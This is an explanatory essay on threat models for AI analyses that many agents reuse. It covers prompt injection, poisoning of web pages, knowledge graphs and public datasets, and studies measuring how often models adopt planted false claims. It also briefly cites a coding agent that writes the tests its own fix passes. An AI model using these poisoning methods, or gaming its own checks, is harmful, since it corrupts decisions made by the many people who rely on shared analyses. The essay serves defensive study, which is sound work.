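# Security threat models for AI analysis that many people and agents reuse

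## What a shared AI analysis is and what a threat model does

A shared AI analysis is a report, assessment, summary or stored claim that someone has produced with an AI system and that many people or other AI systems rely on. Most of these users build on its conclusions without rechecking the evidence, which saves effort but means that one error can spread to many places. A threat model is a structured account of what someone wants to protect, from whom, how harm could occur, and under what assumptions. Security engineers usually write threat models for software and networks, but an analysis can have one too if some parts are adjusted.

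### How an AI output becomes a premise

Most of these systems are built on a language model, a neural network made up of a very large set of numerical weights. Developers train it on enormous amounts of text to predict the next word. *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* (Rescorla, 2026) gives the example of the phrase "four score and seven", after which the most likely word is "years". Developers then train the model further on a much smaller set of examples so that it can hold a conversation or answer a question. On its own, a model has only its training data, so it lacks information about events after the training ended. In retrieval, software fills that gap by searching a document store or the web for passages relevant to the user's question and adding them to the model's input along with the question.

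An agent adds the ability to act. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes an agent as software that prompts a model repeatedly, processes each output (for instance by calling a function that the output names) and feeds the result into the next prompt. In Rescorla's more detailed account, a wrapper program sends the model the user's request and a list of available tools. The model returns either an answer or a specially formatted request for one of the tools. If the model requests a tool, the wrapper runs it and passes the result back without notifying the user, and the loop repeats until the model returns an answer. Some agents also have persistent memory, which they write to in one session and read from in later ones.

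One agent's output can become another agent's premise in a few steps. An agent searches the web for information on a product, reads a few dozen pages and writes a report, which its owner publishes or files in a company document store. A week later, another agent, working for someone else, retrieves the report because it matches a query, saves the conclusion to memory and cites it in a briefing. The report appears in the second agent's input as retrieved text, alongside the primary sources. The second agent has reused the conclusion, meaning that it took the conclusion as a premise without deriving it again. If the conclusion is false, the agent has also adopted a false claim, meaning that it now asserts the claim, or depends on it, in output that others will read.

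AI analyses that many people reuse already exist. "Deep research" agents search many sources and return a report with citations. In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) note that the latest of these agents compare findings across sources and revise their plans when the findings conflict. They add that evaluations still largely measure whether claims match the retrieved text and whether citations are correct. A report that faithfully repeats a false source could do well on both measures. Shared knowledge bases are another example, and Marchal and colleagues report that people now use language models to create entire encyclopedias. They also cite an estimate that AI generates all or part of about 9% of published US news articles.

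On the social network X, readers can attach "community notes" to misleading posts, and a note appears to everyone once enough readers across the political spectrum rate it helpful. Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) reports that the first bot-written notes had appeared in the preceding months, under the same human approval process as other notes. Public consultation is a natural next use for shared AI analysis. An agency with tens of thousands of comments on a proposed rule can have a model summarise them, and the officials who decide will then know the comments mostly through the summary. Forethought proposes a more limited use, in which AI tools would flag misleading rhetoric for legislative staff as they read briefings and public comments.

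An AI analysis costs less per reader when many people share it. Forethought roughly guesses that an AI-written note on one post takes 1,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), which costs one to ten cents with a high-quality model. Split among a thousand readers, ten cents is a hundredth of a cent each. For a tool that screens every sentence as a person reads, Forethought allows five model calls of 1,000 tokens per sentence, so screening one sentence for one reader takes five times as many tokens as the whole note. An hour's reading, at 30 pages of 20 sentences, takes three million tokens and costs at least a dollar, perhaps tens or hundreds. Forethought thinks five calls a sentence is probably excessive, and prices may well fall, but the gap is wide enough to explain why people would pay for an analysis once and share it.

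Marchal and colleagues, at Google DeepMind and Google Research, call systems that produce knowledge in this way epistemic AI agents. They define an epistemic AI agent as an entity that can pursue epistemic goals autonomously, without sustained human input, and that actively shapes the external epistemic environment through its actions. Epistemic goals concern knowledge, understanding and truth, and include acquiring information and avoiding error. The definition leaves open whether an AI system can have justified beliefs, which philosophers dispute. Marchal and colleagues hold that the effects on people and other agents are what count for ethics and safety. The roles they list are mostly future ones and include scientists, forecasters and "archivists", which would reorganise stores of knowledge and so influence what stays easy to find.

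Because this definition requires autonomy, it covers less than shared analysis does. Someone who types one question into a chatbot and posts the answer has not used an epistemic agent by this definition, but everyone who builds on the answer still inherits its errors.

### How an analysis goes wrong

Corruption is any change, deliberate or accidental, that makes a shared analysis false or misleading. Marchal and colleagues imagine an accidental case in which an agent reporting on market sentiment collects social media posts, including a piece of fiction about a company's coming collapse, and reports the collapse as news. Other AI systems take in the report and spread it further. Rescorla notes the more basic difficulty that even the designers of an AI system cannot reliably predict how it will behave on new input, and that many models give different answers to the same prompt on different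 occasions.

Prompt injection is one of two common forms of deliberate corruption. In this attack, text that a model should treat as data acts as an instruction instead. NIST explains that this is possible because applications send instructions and data to the model through the same channel. The attack is indirect when a third party plants the text in a web page or document that the system will later retrieve. Rescorla cites a 2025 finding by Lin that 18 academic preprints contained hidden instructions meant to win favourable verdicts from AI reviewers. It is unclear whether they worked.

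Data poisoning happens earlier, when an adversary controls part of the model's training data and so influences what the model later produces. People also speak of "poisoning" a knowledge base that a system retrieves from. NIST discusses that under indirect prompt injection because it doesn't affect the model's training.

### An invented example: the pump controller

This example and its figures are made up. An AI agent assesses a pump controller, the small computer that starts, stops and regulates a water pump, and wrongly concludes that it is safe to connect to a network. Purchasing agents, which are programs that compare equipment for buyers, read the assessment at 1,000 water utilities, 20 utilities a day for 50 days, and 60% of these agents adopt the verdict. Each agent that adopts it writes a brief that three more agents read, and each of those has a 20% chance of adopting it too.

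These figures are enough to work out how far the verdict spreads, but not how it came to be false. The manufacturer's web page may list a security feature that the product lacks, somebody may have planted an instruction in a document that the assessing agent retrieved, or the agent may have mixed up two model numbers. The purchasing agents receive the same sentence in each case.

### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

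Security engineers classify harms by the property that an incident damages. The U.S. Code's *§ 3552. Definitions* defines the three standard properties. Confidentiality means preserving authorised restrictions on access and disclosure. Integrity means guarding against improper modification or destruction of information, and availability means timely and reliable access to it. If a thief copies the manufacturer's unpublished designs, the incident damages confidentiality. If the assessment goes offline on the day a utility needs it, the incident damages availability. A false verdict on a page that was always public and that everyone can still read is a failure of integrity, with confidentiality and availability intact.

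Most definitions of integrity in NIST's glossary require that nobody has changed the data without authority since it was created. A verdict that was false when the agent wrote it still meets these definitions if nobody has changed it since. For a shared analysis, integrity has to mean that the content is correct as well as unaltered.

NIST's 2025 vocabulary for attacks on AI covers only some of these failures. It defines an integrity violation as an attacker forcing an AI system to misperform against its intended objectives, so that the output serves the attacker's aims. NIST also observes that attackers can exploit the trust people place in AI systems for research. A planted instruction in the pump case would count as an integrity violation, but the mixed-up model numbers would not, because no attacker caused them.

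### The parts of a threat model

Threat modelling lets people make security decisions rationally and defend them afterwards, according to *Threat modeling in practice* by OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security. The modelling produces what OWASP calls an assurance argument, a few high-level claims that are each supported by evidence or narrower claims. For the pump assessment, a high-level claim might be "no single web page can reverse the verdict", and the modeller would then have to show why.

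The first part is the asset, which Microsoft's *Threat Modeling* defines as a resource of value, such as the data in a database. In the pump case, the asset in a threat model for the analysis is the verdict, and in particular its correctness when a buyer relies on it. The controller and the utility's network also need protection, but they are not the asset in this model. *Guide to Data-Centric System Threat Modeling* (Souppaya and Scarfone, 2016) describes a method that also starts from selected data. That data sits within a system, whereas the verdict passes through the systems of 1,000 utilities and then through those of whoever reads the briefs.

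The next part of a threat model is the adversary. Rescorla describes a threat model in terms of the attackers who might try to subvert a system, their capabilities and their objectives. Microsoft defines a threat more broadly, as a potential occurrence, "malicious or otherwise", that might damage an asset. The broader definition suits shared analysis better because the mixed-up model numbers can do as much damage as a lie.

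If there is an adversary, their objective affects what counts as success. A manufacturer that wants sales needs many utilities to adopt the verdict, while an intruder who wants a way into a water system may need only one.

A capability is something the modeller assumes the adversary can do. NIST lists four for attacks on generative AI, and each has a counterpart in the example.

| Capability | What it allows | In the pump-controller case |
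|---|---|---|
| Resource control | Changing documents or web pages that the system takes in while it runs | Editing a product page that the assessing agent reads |
| Query access | Sending requests to the model | Putting questions to the assessing agent and studying its answers |
| Training data control | Inserting or changing training samples | Publishing misleading pages about the controller before developers collect training text |
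| Model control | Changing the model's parameters | Supplying an altered model to the firm that runs the assessing agent |

Some of these are much harder than others. The manufacturer already controls its own product page, so it doesn't need to break into anything. Altering the model is much harder for an outsider, unless the firm uses a model that someone else has modified. Adversaries also differ in what they know, and NIST's range runs from full knowledge of a system, including the model's weights, to almost none.

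OWASP's *CRV2 AppThreatModeling* describes the entry points of an ordinary application as the places where an attacker could interact with it. For a shared assessment, these include the pages the assessing agent retrieves, its memory, the requests it receives, the data behind its model, and the store that holds the finished assessment. Every reuse adds more entry points, because somebody could alter each brief or an agent could garble it. An attacker with no access to the original assessment might still reach a brief.

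A trust boundary is a line across which information passes from a less trusted part of a system to a more trusted one. According to guidance from Tufts University, calls across such a line, for example between the public internet and a private network, often need authentication and authorisation. In the pump case, one boundary runs between the open web and the assessing agent, and another between the published assessment and each purchasing agent. Authentication at the second boundary can establish who issued the assessment and that the text arrived unchanged, but not that the controller is safe.

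Drawing these lines is harder when many parties take part. Rescorla counts at least five in software that transcribes a medical visit: the patient, the health care provider, the transcription company, the model provider and the electronic record company. In AI deployments generally, misbehaviour by any one party can make the whole system misbehave.

The last part is the assumption, a condition that the modeller takes as given, and it matters whether anyone writes it down. Farrell (2019), in *draft-farrell-etm*, quotes an assumption from the threat model that engineers have commonly used to design internet protocols, that the computers at either end of an exchange "have not themselves been compromised". This lets designers concentrate on attackers between the two computers. In the pump case, the assumption could hold for every computer at all 1,000 utilities, and the purchasing agents would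 still be reading a false verdict.

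## How corrupted analysis differs from a conventional security breach

In a conventional breach, someone gets into a computer system without permission, or gets it to run code that its owner did not choose. The SolarWinds breach is a useful comparison with the pump controller because there, too, many organisations took in something harmful from a supplier they trusted. SolarWinds sells network-monitoring software called Orion. According to a January 2022 report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, Russia's foreign intelligence service breached the company's networks as early as January 2019. In February 2020 the intruders began adding malicious code to a file that SolarWinds then shipped in ordinary Orion updates. The file did nothing on a customer's machine for about two weeks, then collected information about the system and, in some cases, contacted the intruders, who decided whether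 to go further. A security firm first found evidence of the campaign in November 2020.

| | SolarWinds | The pump assessment |
|---|---|---|
| What the incident damages | Customers' control over their own systems, and the confidentiality of their data | The correctness of a verdict that was public all along |
| How the victim's system behaves | It runs hidden code and contacts the intruders' servers | It reads a document and follows its owner's purchasing rules |
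| What access the attacker needs | Entry to the supplier's networks, then a way into each chosen customer | Control of one page that the assessing agent reads |
| What fixes the scale of harm | How many customers install the update, and how many of them the intruders pursue | How many readers adopt the verdict and pass it on |
| What evidence remains | A malicious file and unexplained network traffic | An ordinary sentence in an ordinary document |
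| What repair means | Removing the code, replacing passwords and keys, searching for hidden access | Correcting the verdict and whatever people have built on it |

The difference in scale comes from how much work the attacker must do for each victim. SolarWinds estimated that nearly 18,000 customers could have received a corrupted update, but that the intruders compromised fewer than 100 of them. They chose customers with valuable intelligence, including nine US federal agencies. In the pump example, 600 of the 1,000 purchasing agents adopt the verdict, and a manufacturer that planted it doesn't need to know which ones. But an intruder who wants to get into a water system still has to break in after the false verdict puts a weak device on the network.

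Repair is uncertain in both cases. SC Media quotes GAO's warning that the SolarWinds intruders might still have hidden access to some networks even after the clean-up. If a utility relied on the pump assessment, wiping and reinstalling every computer it owns wouldn't cancel its order for the controller. Deleting the assessment wouldn't change the briefs that cite it either.

The two kinds of incident can also overlap. If someone breaks into the publisher's document store and changes "unsafe" to "safe", the publisher has suffered a conventional breach, but the utilities that read the altered verdict have not.

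### A wrong decision with nothing broken

At one of the 1,000 utilities, the purchasing agent logs in to the document store with its own valid credentials and downloads the assessment over an encrypted connection. It checks that the publisher's digital signature is genuine and that the model number matches the product on its shortlist. The utility buys only network equipment that a recognised assessor has cleared. The assessment clears this controller, so the agent recommends it, and the utility buys a controller that it should not connect to its network. A virus scanner would find nothing, because the file contains only text. An auditor reading the agent's log would see that the agent had permission for every step and performed each one correctly.

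Raghavan and Schneier (2025) argue in *Agentic AI's OODA Loop Problem* that an agent has to read sources that adversaries can control, because that is where the useful information is. (OODA stands for observe, orient, decide and act.) Stopping models from inventing facts would therefore not be enough, since an AI that interprets its inputs accurately can still be "fully corrupt". They call this kind of attack "indistinguishable from normal operation because it is normal operation".

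That claim is slightly too strong for the assessing agent. If a planted instruction made it write "safe", it departed from what its developers intended, and a full log of what it read might show where this happened. The claim holds for the purchasing agents, which never saw the instruction.

The utility's design was still at fault, because it assumed that a recognised assessor would be right when it could have asked for a second opinion. Tools that look for faulty or infected machines won't find that assumption.

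### What a signature proves

To sign a document, the publisher's software computes a short fingerprint of the text and combines it with a secret key. Anyone can then check the result with a matching public key, and the check fails if even one character has changed. A valid signature therefore shows that whoever held the secret key signed exactly this text. This helps people detect altered copies when an assessment passes through many hands, but it can't show whether the verdict was wrong when the publisher signed it, because the calculation doesn't depend on whether the text is correct.

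A signature doesn't show that the signer's own systems were secure. As BTW Media notes, SolarWinds distributed the corrupted Orion releases with its signature. A buyer who accepts signed assessments and questions unsigned ones will scrutinize a false signed assessment less than a true unsigned one.

### Accident and attack

The purchasing agents read the same sentence whether an attack or a mix-up caused it, and programmers have met this problem before. In *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Thompson (1984) described a flaw he had deliberately put into a program, and remarked that people would call it a bug if it were not deliberate. His intention made it a "Trojan horse", and nobody could tell that intention from the code.

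A utility that learns the verdict is false should stop relying on it, whatever the cause. The publisher has more reason to find out what happened, because the cause can point to other errors. Someone who planted one instruction may have planted others. If the agent mixed up two model numbers, a second product probably has the wrong verdict too.

### Precedents: compilers, XZ Utils and DNS

Thompson's lecture is also the classic account of how one upstream change can affect many programs. A compiler turns human-readable source code into the binary a computer runs. Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, described altering a compiler so that whenever it compiled the Unix login program, it made that program accept a password of his choosing. Anyone who read the compiler's source would have noticed this, so he added a second alteration that detected when the compiler was compiling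 a new version of itself and inserted both alterations again. After compiling this source once and installing the result, he could delete the alterations from the source, and every compiler built from it using the installed compiler would still have the flaw. Thompson concluded that you can't trust code you did not totally create yourself, and that no amount of checking the source will protect you from untrusted code.

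A false conclusion can similarly persist after the error is removed from its source. Suppose the manufacturer corrects its product page a month after the assessing agent read it. The verdict is still in the assessment and in the purchasing agents' memories and briefs, but anyone who goes back to the page finds nothing wrong. Raghavan and Schneier draw the same parallel. An agent's summary of a conversation can retain a planted instruction, and clearing the history means losing everything else in it. Thompson's alteration reproduced itself exactly, but a language model copies less reliably because it rewrites what it reads and may drop, soften or contradict a verdict.

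Programs are also easier to check than Thompson's conclusion suggests. *Trusting Trust*, a set of personal notes published online, reports that Thompson carried out the attack and that a colleague noticed it because the compiler grew by one byte each time it compiled itself. That story is second-hand, but there is also a systematic check called diverse double-compiling, which wiert.me's *Ken Thompson* (2016) lists as a countermeasure. The checker compiles the suspect compiler's source with an unrelated compiler, uses the result to compile the same source again, and compares the output with the suspect compiler byte by byte. If neither compiler has been tampered with and the build is repeatable, the two should match.

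XZ Utils, a free compression package that many Linux systems use, is a more recent case. Freund (2024), in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, explained that he began investigating because remote logins were using too much processing power. In his test, a failed login took about 0.8 seconds with the affected version and 0.3 seconds without it. He first suspected the copy distributed by Debian, a version of Linux, then found that the problem came from the XZ project itself. Part of the malicious code was in the downloadable release files but not in the public source code, so comparing the two revealed a mismatch. Hackaday's *Security Alert* (2024) dates the two affected releases to late February and 9 March 2024. Freund published on 29 March, before most Linux distributions had adopted the releases.

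Freund still had to infer whether the contributor who added the code was an attacker or the victim of one. He thought direct involvement more likely, because the contributor had gone on several mailing lists to discuss "fixes" for the errors the code caused. Liguori (2024) replied the same day and inferred that the attacker held the project's signing key and could have altered older releases too. Intent was a matter of judgement even though Freund and Liguori had a public record of who changed what, and a reader of the pump assessment would usually have no such record.

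Malicious code has to do something, and in these cases its actions left traces. Freund noticed slow logins, Thompson's colleague reportedly noticed a growing file, and SolarWinds customers' machines contacted strange servers. Corrupted analysis may leave no such trace, because an agent takes no longer to read a false sentence than a true one.

DNS cache poisoning is closer to the pump case because the victim's computer doesn't run any malicious code. The domain name system (DNS) translates a website's name into the numerical address computers use to reach it. A computer usually gets this address from a shared server called a resolver, which stores recent answers in a cache for reuse. In cache poisoning, an attacker gets the resolver to accept a forged answer, which it then gives to everyone who asks for that name. Their computers, like the purchasing agents, work properly and rely on a source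 they have good reason to trust.

DNS is easier to defend, however. A cached answer expires and the resolver looks it up again, so a forged answer disappears unless the attacker plants it again. An assessment can stay in use for years. The owner of a domain also decides what its address is, so an answer the owner has signed is correct almost by definition. Nobody has that authority over whether a pump controller is safe, and even the manufacturer's signed statement that it is safe can be wrong.

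In all of these precedents, as in the pump case, one upstream change affects many downstream victims, most of whom have no practical way to inspect what they receive. But in the precedents, an investigator can compare a tampered program with its source code or an earlier release, and a forged DNS answer with the owner's record. A judgement often has no known good copy to compare it with. Two competent engineers may disagree about whether a controller is safe enough to connect, and an assessment that contradicts all the others may be correct.

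Some claims in an assessment can be checked against a reference. The model number is on the device, and a tester can find out whether a listed security feature exists. A threat model can treat these claims much as it would treat software. The step from these facts to the verdict is harder to handle.

### Neglected integrity or a new attack surface

Security researchers disagree about how to classify this problem. Bruce Schneier, a security technologist at the Harvard Kennedy School, treats it as a matter of data integrity, a known part of security that he thinks the field has neglected. In *The Age of Integrity* (2025), on his blog Schneier on Security, he distinguishes a narrow sense of integrity, in which nobody tampers with data in transit or storage, from a broad one, in which data is correct and accurate from collection to deletion. In the broad sense, a system that fails to guarantee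 accuracy has suffered an integrity breach even if nobody manipulated anything, so mixed-up model numbers count as a breach. Clive Robinson, commenting under the essay, objected that integrity only means that data arrives unchanged, so even garbage data has integrity if nothing alters it. Robinson's usage is close to most formal definitions, but like them it doesn't treat a verdict that was false from the start as an integrity breach.

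Schneier and Davi Ottenheimer divide integrity into four kinds in *AI Agents Need Data Integrity* (2025). Input integrity is the quality and authenticity of the data that enters a system, which a false product page or a planted instruction would violate. Processing integrity means that the system turns inputs into outputs correctly, so it fails if the assessing agent confuses two model numbers. Storage integrity means that information stays correct while a system stores and communicates it, so it fails if somebody edits the finished assessment. Contextual integrity requires information to flow according to the norms of its setting. Their example of a violation is a smart speaker that builds advertising profiles from family conversations. In the pump case, a violation might be a public assessment that reveals a utility's private network plans.

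The boundaries are not sharp. Schneier and Ottenheimer classify SolarWinds as a storage failure, although the intruders tampered with the process that packaged the software. Most of the controls they propose, such as authenticating sources and signing sensor readings, establish where data came from or whether it has changed. They also recommend diverse input channels that a system can check against each other, which could catch a false verdict.

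In that essay, which Schneier posted in August 2025, they wrote that the tools for building systems with integrity already exist and that people need to change their mindset. Raghavan and Schneier were less confident by October. They called for "semantic integrity", which would cover interpretation and context as well as data, and asked "how do you checksum a thought?" They also questioned whether today's AI architectures permit integrity at all.

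In *Accountable partial understanding* (2026), Josiah Dykstra of RTX BBN Technologies argues that the gap between what a system does and what any responsible person understands of it has become an "epistemic attack surface" ("epistemic" means relating to knowledge). He accepts that nobody ever fully understood large software systems, and he cites Thompson too. But in his view the situation has changed because software now also produces the summaries, tests and explanations that people use to judge software. His paper is conceptual and reports no experiment, and he calls the approach a framework, not a completed method.

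Dykstra sorts attacks into four categories that can overlap:

- Attacks on intent exploit the gap between what people want and how an agent interprets its instructions. If a utility asks for "a safe controller" and its agent takes that to mean one that some assessment calls safe, an attacker only has to supply the assessment.
- Attacks on evidence exploit the gap between what a piece of evidence shows and what people take it to show. Dykstra's example is a coding agent that writes a repair and then writes the tests that the repair passes.
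- Attacks on delegation exploit the authority that an agent already has. If the purchasing agent can place orders, an attacker can get it to order the controller without breaking into it.
- Attacks on human comprehension exploit the limits of the people who are meant to supervise. An engineer who gets a fluent brief, an "approve" button and no time to check will probably approve. Dykstra calls a person in that position a "liability sink", someone who takes the blame without being able to control the outcome.

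Schneier's account fits the mixed-up model numbers better because it classes them as a processing failure, which points the publisher to the step that went wrong. Dykstra's categories all describe attacks, but nobody attacked anything here. His remedies also suit an organisation that supervises its own agents and can make somebody responsible for each claim, whereas the pump verdict passes through 1,000 separate utilities with no common supervisor. Correctness is a property of the verdict itself, so it applies wherever the verdict goes.

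Dykstra's account handles a different version of the example better. Suppose the manufacturer states on its page that the controller passed a test of its password protection, and the assessing agent concludes that the controller is safe to connect. The page is accurate, authentic and unaltered. Schneier and Ottenheimer could call the conclusion a processing failure, but the controls they suggest for processing (formally verifying algorithms, protecting models cryptographically and monitoring for anomalous behaviour) would probably miss it, because the agent has only drawn a broad conclusion from a narrow test. Dykstra's category of attacks on evidence describes this precisely. He would have the agent state in its assessment what the test covered, and have something independent of the agent check the conclusion. He adds that two models with the same prompts, tools, data sources and incentives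 are not really independent, which is also a reason for caution when checking one input channel against another.

For shared analysis, broad integrity is the better term for what needs protecting, because it covers accidents and doesn't depend on who the reader is. Dykstra's categories are more useful for finding how harm could occur, especially through evidence and human comprehension. Intent and delegation matter mostly after a utility's agent receives the false verdict, when they affect what the agent does with it.

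## Corrupting the sources and knowledge stores that AI systems read

An attacker can corrupt an AI system's analysis by changing what the system reads, without touching the system itself. In the pump-controller example, a false page affects the verdict only if it ranks high enough in the search results for the assessing agent to open it and the model then relies on it. When both happen, the agent can state its verdict as confidently as one that rests on good evidence.

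### Three levels of access

Anyone with a website can publish on the open web, but an attacker's new page has to compete with everything else on the subject.

A shared repository is a site where many people share material, such as Wikipedia, GitHub or Kaggle. An attacker needs an account to contribute and must sometimes get past moderators, but the planted material then becomes searchable on the site and benefits from some of its reputation. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) describes Wikipedia articles that cite the Pravda network, a large group of pro-Kremlin websites. An assistant that never opens those websites could still pick up their claims from Wikipedia.

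Repositories also spread entries that may have been written innocently. In *Russia Is Trying to Groom AI Into Repeating Its Lies*, Lautman describes a software engineer who asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude for maps of Ukraine and found that all three coloured Crimea as Russian. He traced this partly to Natural Earth, a free mapping database used by thousands of applications, which lists Russia as the sovereign there. Lautman considers this part of a Russian campaign, but someone who only wanted to record which country controls the territory could have written the same entry.

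A private store is an organisation's own collection of documents or data. An attacker usually needs a login to write to it, or has to trick someone who has one. But a false claim planted there comes from a source the owner has told the agent to use, and the store may contain nothing else on the subject. False claims can also enter without a break-in, as when a utility copies public security advisories into its document store and one of them is a false advisory from a blog.

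### Writing to a private store

In *Oracle Poisoning*, Kereopa-Yorke, Diaz and colleagues (2026) altered a knowledge graph, a database that stores things as nodes and their relations as links. The graph described a working software system in about 42 million nodes, so that agents could look up, for instance, which functions call which. The agents' connections shared a database session that didn't enforce individual permissions, so anyone who could log in to the tool could change the graph as well as read it.

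In the main scenario, the researchers added three nodes describing a chain of functions, including a nonexistent one that cleaned user input before it reached a database. Cleaning input protects against SQL injection, an attack in which someone types database commands into a form field. Before the change, the agent replied that it couldn't confirm any such protection. Afterwards, it followed the chain and concluded that the risk appeared to be mitigated. The researchers had planted false facts but no instructions, and the agent reasoned soundly from those facts.

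They then asked nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google 30 times each whether SQL injection was mitigated. One trial timed out, and in the other 269 the model accepted the false claim. A stand-in tool supplied the false data in these trials, but a repeat with a live altered database gave consistent results. Those 269 include six answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6 that the raters first classed as mixed. The researchers reclassified them because their caveats had nothing to do with whether the data was sound. Without those six, the count is 263 of 269.

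However, the result depends heavily on the question. When the researchers asked three of the models to analyse the function's security instead of answering yes or no, the models hedged more and acceptance fell to 3%, 7% and 55%. A purchasing agent that asks "is this controller safe to connect?" is asking a yes-or-no question, the kind that led to higher acceptance.

The false data also has to be plausible. Three models accepted none of the nodes with suspicious names, 15–32% of those with reasonable names but other warning signs (such as the wrong file type), and all of the competent forgeries. When the researchers altered the graph to present obviously insecure code as established practice, acceptance was only 0–20%. The models recognised the code as bad whatever the graph contained, so they were judging the content and not its source.

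Changing an existing record worked about as well as adding new ones. The researchers edited a function's entry to show that the security team had reviewed it. Even when shown the entry before and after the edit, three models accepted the new version in at least 96.6% of trials, apparently taking it for an ordinary update. Models might make the same assumption about an edit to a finished pump assessment.

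The models accepted the claim much less often when they could check a second source. In a small test, the researchers gave three models a tool for searching the source code, which didn't contain the cleaning function. Two models no longer accepted the claim in any of ten trials, and the third accepted it in two of the eight trials it completed. In most answers, the models pointed out the contradiction and recommended investigating it.

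But a claim's absence from a second source counts against it only if the claim, when true, would have to appear there. In another test, the agent searched records of the programmers' assigned work, found no trace of the function, and explained that "not all code changes are tracked in work items". That explanation was reasonable, since a function can exist without a work item, though not without source code.

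How the data arrives can also affect whether a model accepts the claim. GPT-5.1 accepted it in none of 30 trials when the researchers pasted the data into the conversation as text, and in all 30 when the data came from a tool. A test that pastes a false document into a chat window may therefore make an agent look safer than it is.

Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues point out that read-only access would stop agents from changing the graph through their connections, with few drawbacks. It wouldn't protect the process that fills the graph. They tested only one production system. They also didn't compare it with people, so a human analyst who saw the same records might well have accepted them too.

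### When an agent can refute a false claim

*Poisoned Playbooks* (Park, Choi and Nam, 2026) studies attackers who can publish but can't get into anyone's systems. The attackers target security agents, which look for software vulnerabilities and try to exploit them, usually to test a system's defences. These agents read public write-ups about similar flaws. The researchers wrote false write-ups, spending 30 to 60 minutes on each, and tested them in a private library so that nobody else would find them.

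The tests covered 11 practice challenges with deliberate flaws and 11 real vulnerabilities. The researchers counted a false claim as adopted if the agent's strategy depended on something found only in the false write-up. A successful write-up might lead the agent to dismiss a real flaw as harmless or pursue one that didn't exist.

In some runs the agent received the false write-up directly, and in others it had to find it in a library of 8,651 write-ups. In successful runs the false write-up ranked at or near the top of the search results, and failures often came from the agent rejecting it after reading it. However, the researchers sometimes removed correct write-ups on the same subject, so these rankings don't show how a false write-up would rank if the correct ones were still in the library.

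Park and colleagues explain the results with what they call the Verification Boundary. It sorts claims by the evidence an agent has against them:

- At level 1, the material in front of the agent is enough to confirm or refute the claim. If the agent has the pump controller's source code, it can check whether the code asks for a password.
- At level 2, that material doesn't settle the matter, but the model knows enough from its training to judge the claim. Newer models rejected some of these claims that older ones had adopted.
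- At level 3, neither is enough, often because the claim concerns how other software behaves when it runs. An example would be a claim about how the controller's operating system handles a malformed message. The tested models consistently adopted such claims.

The results for the real vulnerabilities fit this pattern. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected the false claims about three famous ones, including Log4Shell, a 2021 flaw in a widely used logging program. It adopted seven of the eight false claims about vulnerabilities disclosed after its training. It refuted the eighth, about the Redis database, using specific knowledge of how Redis works. An earlier model had adopted that claim.

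The match between levels and results is weaker evidence than it looks, because Park and colleagues assigned levels to the real vulnerabilities partly by whether the agent adopted the claim. This makes "Models adopt level 3 claims" partly true by definition. A challenge involving the SQLite database gives better evidence. All three model families adopted the false claim when no competing account was available, but in a run of the whole system the agent rejected the claim after finding code that contradicted it.

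Level 3 also depends on which checks the agent runs. None of the agents tried to find out exactly which version of a program was installed or to test how it behaved. An agent that did might be able to refute some of the claims these agents adopted.

On five challenges, Park and colleagues told the agent to separate claims it could verify from those it couldn't, and adoption fell from 100% to roughly zero. Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues told models to verify everything their tools returned, but this had no measurable effect. The most likely reason for the difference is that Park's agents could check claims against source code, while the other models had only the altered graph. Park's instruction was also more specific.

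Retrieving several documents also reduced adoption, provided that a correct one existed. Often no correct document exists in the first days after someone discloses a vulnerability, when people most want information. A new pump controller poses a similar problem if the manufacturer's page is the only document about it.

### Altered datasets in public repositories

Contradicting evidence doesn't help an agent that doesn't look for it. In *Distributed Denial of Science*, Gyevnár, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2026) imagine someone who downloads a public dataset, changes it to support a false conclusion and uploads the new version. Honest scientists then use AI agents to research the subject. If the agents use the altered data, the scientists may publish the false conclusion as their own independent finding.

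The researchers tried this on five subjects: hiring discrimination, fertility and immigration in Europe, police traffic stops in Philadelphia, the safety of driverless cars, and generative AI's effect on people's motivation. They made two altered versions of each dataset, one to reject a hypothesis the original supported and one to exaggerate it. One researcher altered the data while another wrote the research prompts separately, and no prompt mentioned a dataset.

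The researchers put the false data in private repositories on GitHub, Hugging Face, Kaggle and the Open Science Framework to keep it off the public internet. They then modified the search results so that the agents saw these repositories as public. Claude Code (running Opus 4.7), Codex (GPT-5.5) and Gemini CLI (Gemini 3.1 Pro) each worked on both versions of every subject, with three prompts and five repetitions, for a total of 450 runs.

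The agents retrieved the altered dataset in 84.22% of runs. In 49.56% of all runs, or about 59% of those with retrieval, the final write-up supported the false conclusion without any caveat. This happened most often with Gemini (62.0%), followed by Claude (55.3%) and Codex (31.3%). The agents flagged manipulation in 6% of runs. Whether the altered data rejected the hypothesis or exaggerated it made no detectable difference.

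The original datasets were still available, but comparing them with the altered ones wouldn't always reveal the tampering. For example, the original Philadelphia data ended in mid-2018, and the altered version added invented records up to the end of 2024, so it would look like an update.

For the data on motivation, the researchers changed original scores, so the two versions did conflict. They also added documentation that criticised the original study's methods and claimed to improve on them. This subject had the highest success rate, 68.9%, though the subjects differ in other ways, so that comparison proves little by itself. But agents that retrieved both versions of a dataset sometimes questioned the original and accepted the forgery, so having two conflicting sources only helps if the agent can tell which one to trust.

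Prompting agents to be more critical lowered the attack's success rate but didn't make them any better at spotting manipulation. Gyevnár and colleagues think the prompts changed which datasets the agents retrieved rather than what they recognised as false. The benefit might have disappeared if the attacker's file had better matched the agents' search terms.

In a second set of 450 runs, agents told to act as rigorous scientists still reached a fully false conclusion 16.67% of the time. The researchers then had agents audit the dataset by looking for papers that cited it, checking its popularity, searching for statistical anomalies, comparing it with related datasets and considering that someone might have poisoned it. The attack never fully succeeded in the audited runs, and agents flagged manipulation in 77.33% of them. Agents still used the altered data in 40% of these runs, but they added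 caveats or did not reach the false conclusion.

The most useful clues were conflicts with related datasets and simple statistical oddities, such as impossible values. The agents in the original experiment must have had access to much of that evidence, but they rarely used it. An attacker who knew about the audit would presumably remove the impossible values first. Making a false dataset agree with every related one would be harder.

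### The Pravda network and the open web

These experiments show what can happen once false material reaches an agent, but they don't measure how often that happens on the open web. The best-known real case is the Pravda network, and researchers disagree about how much it has achieved.

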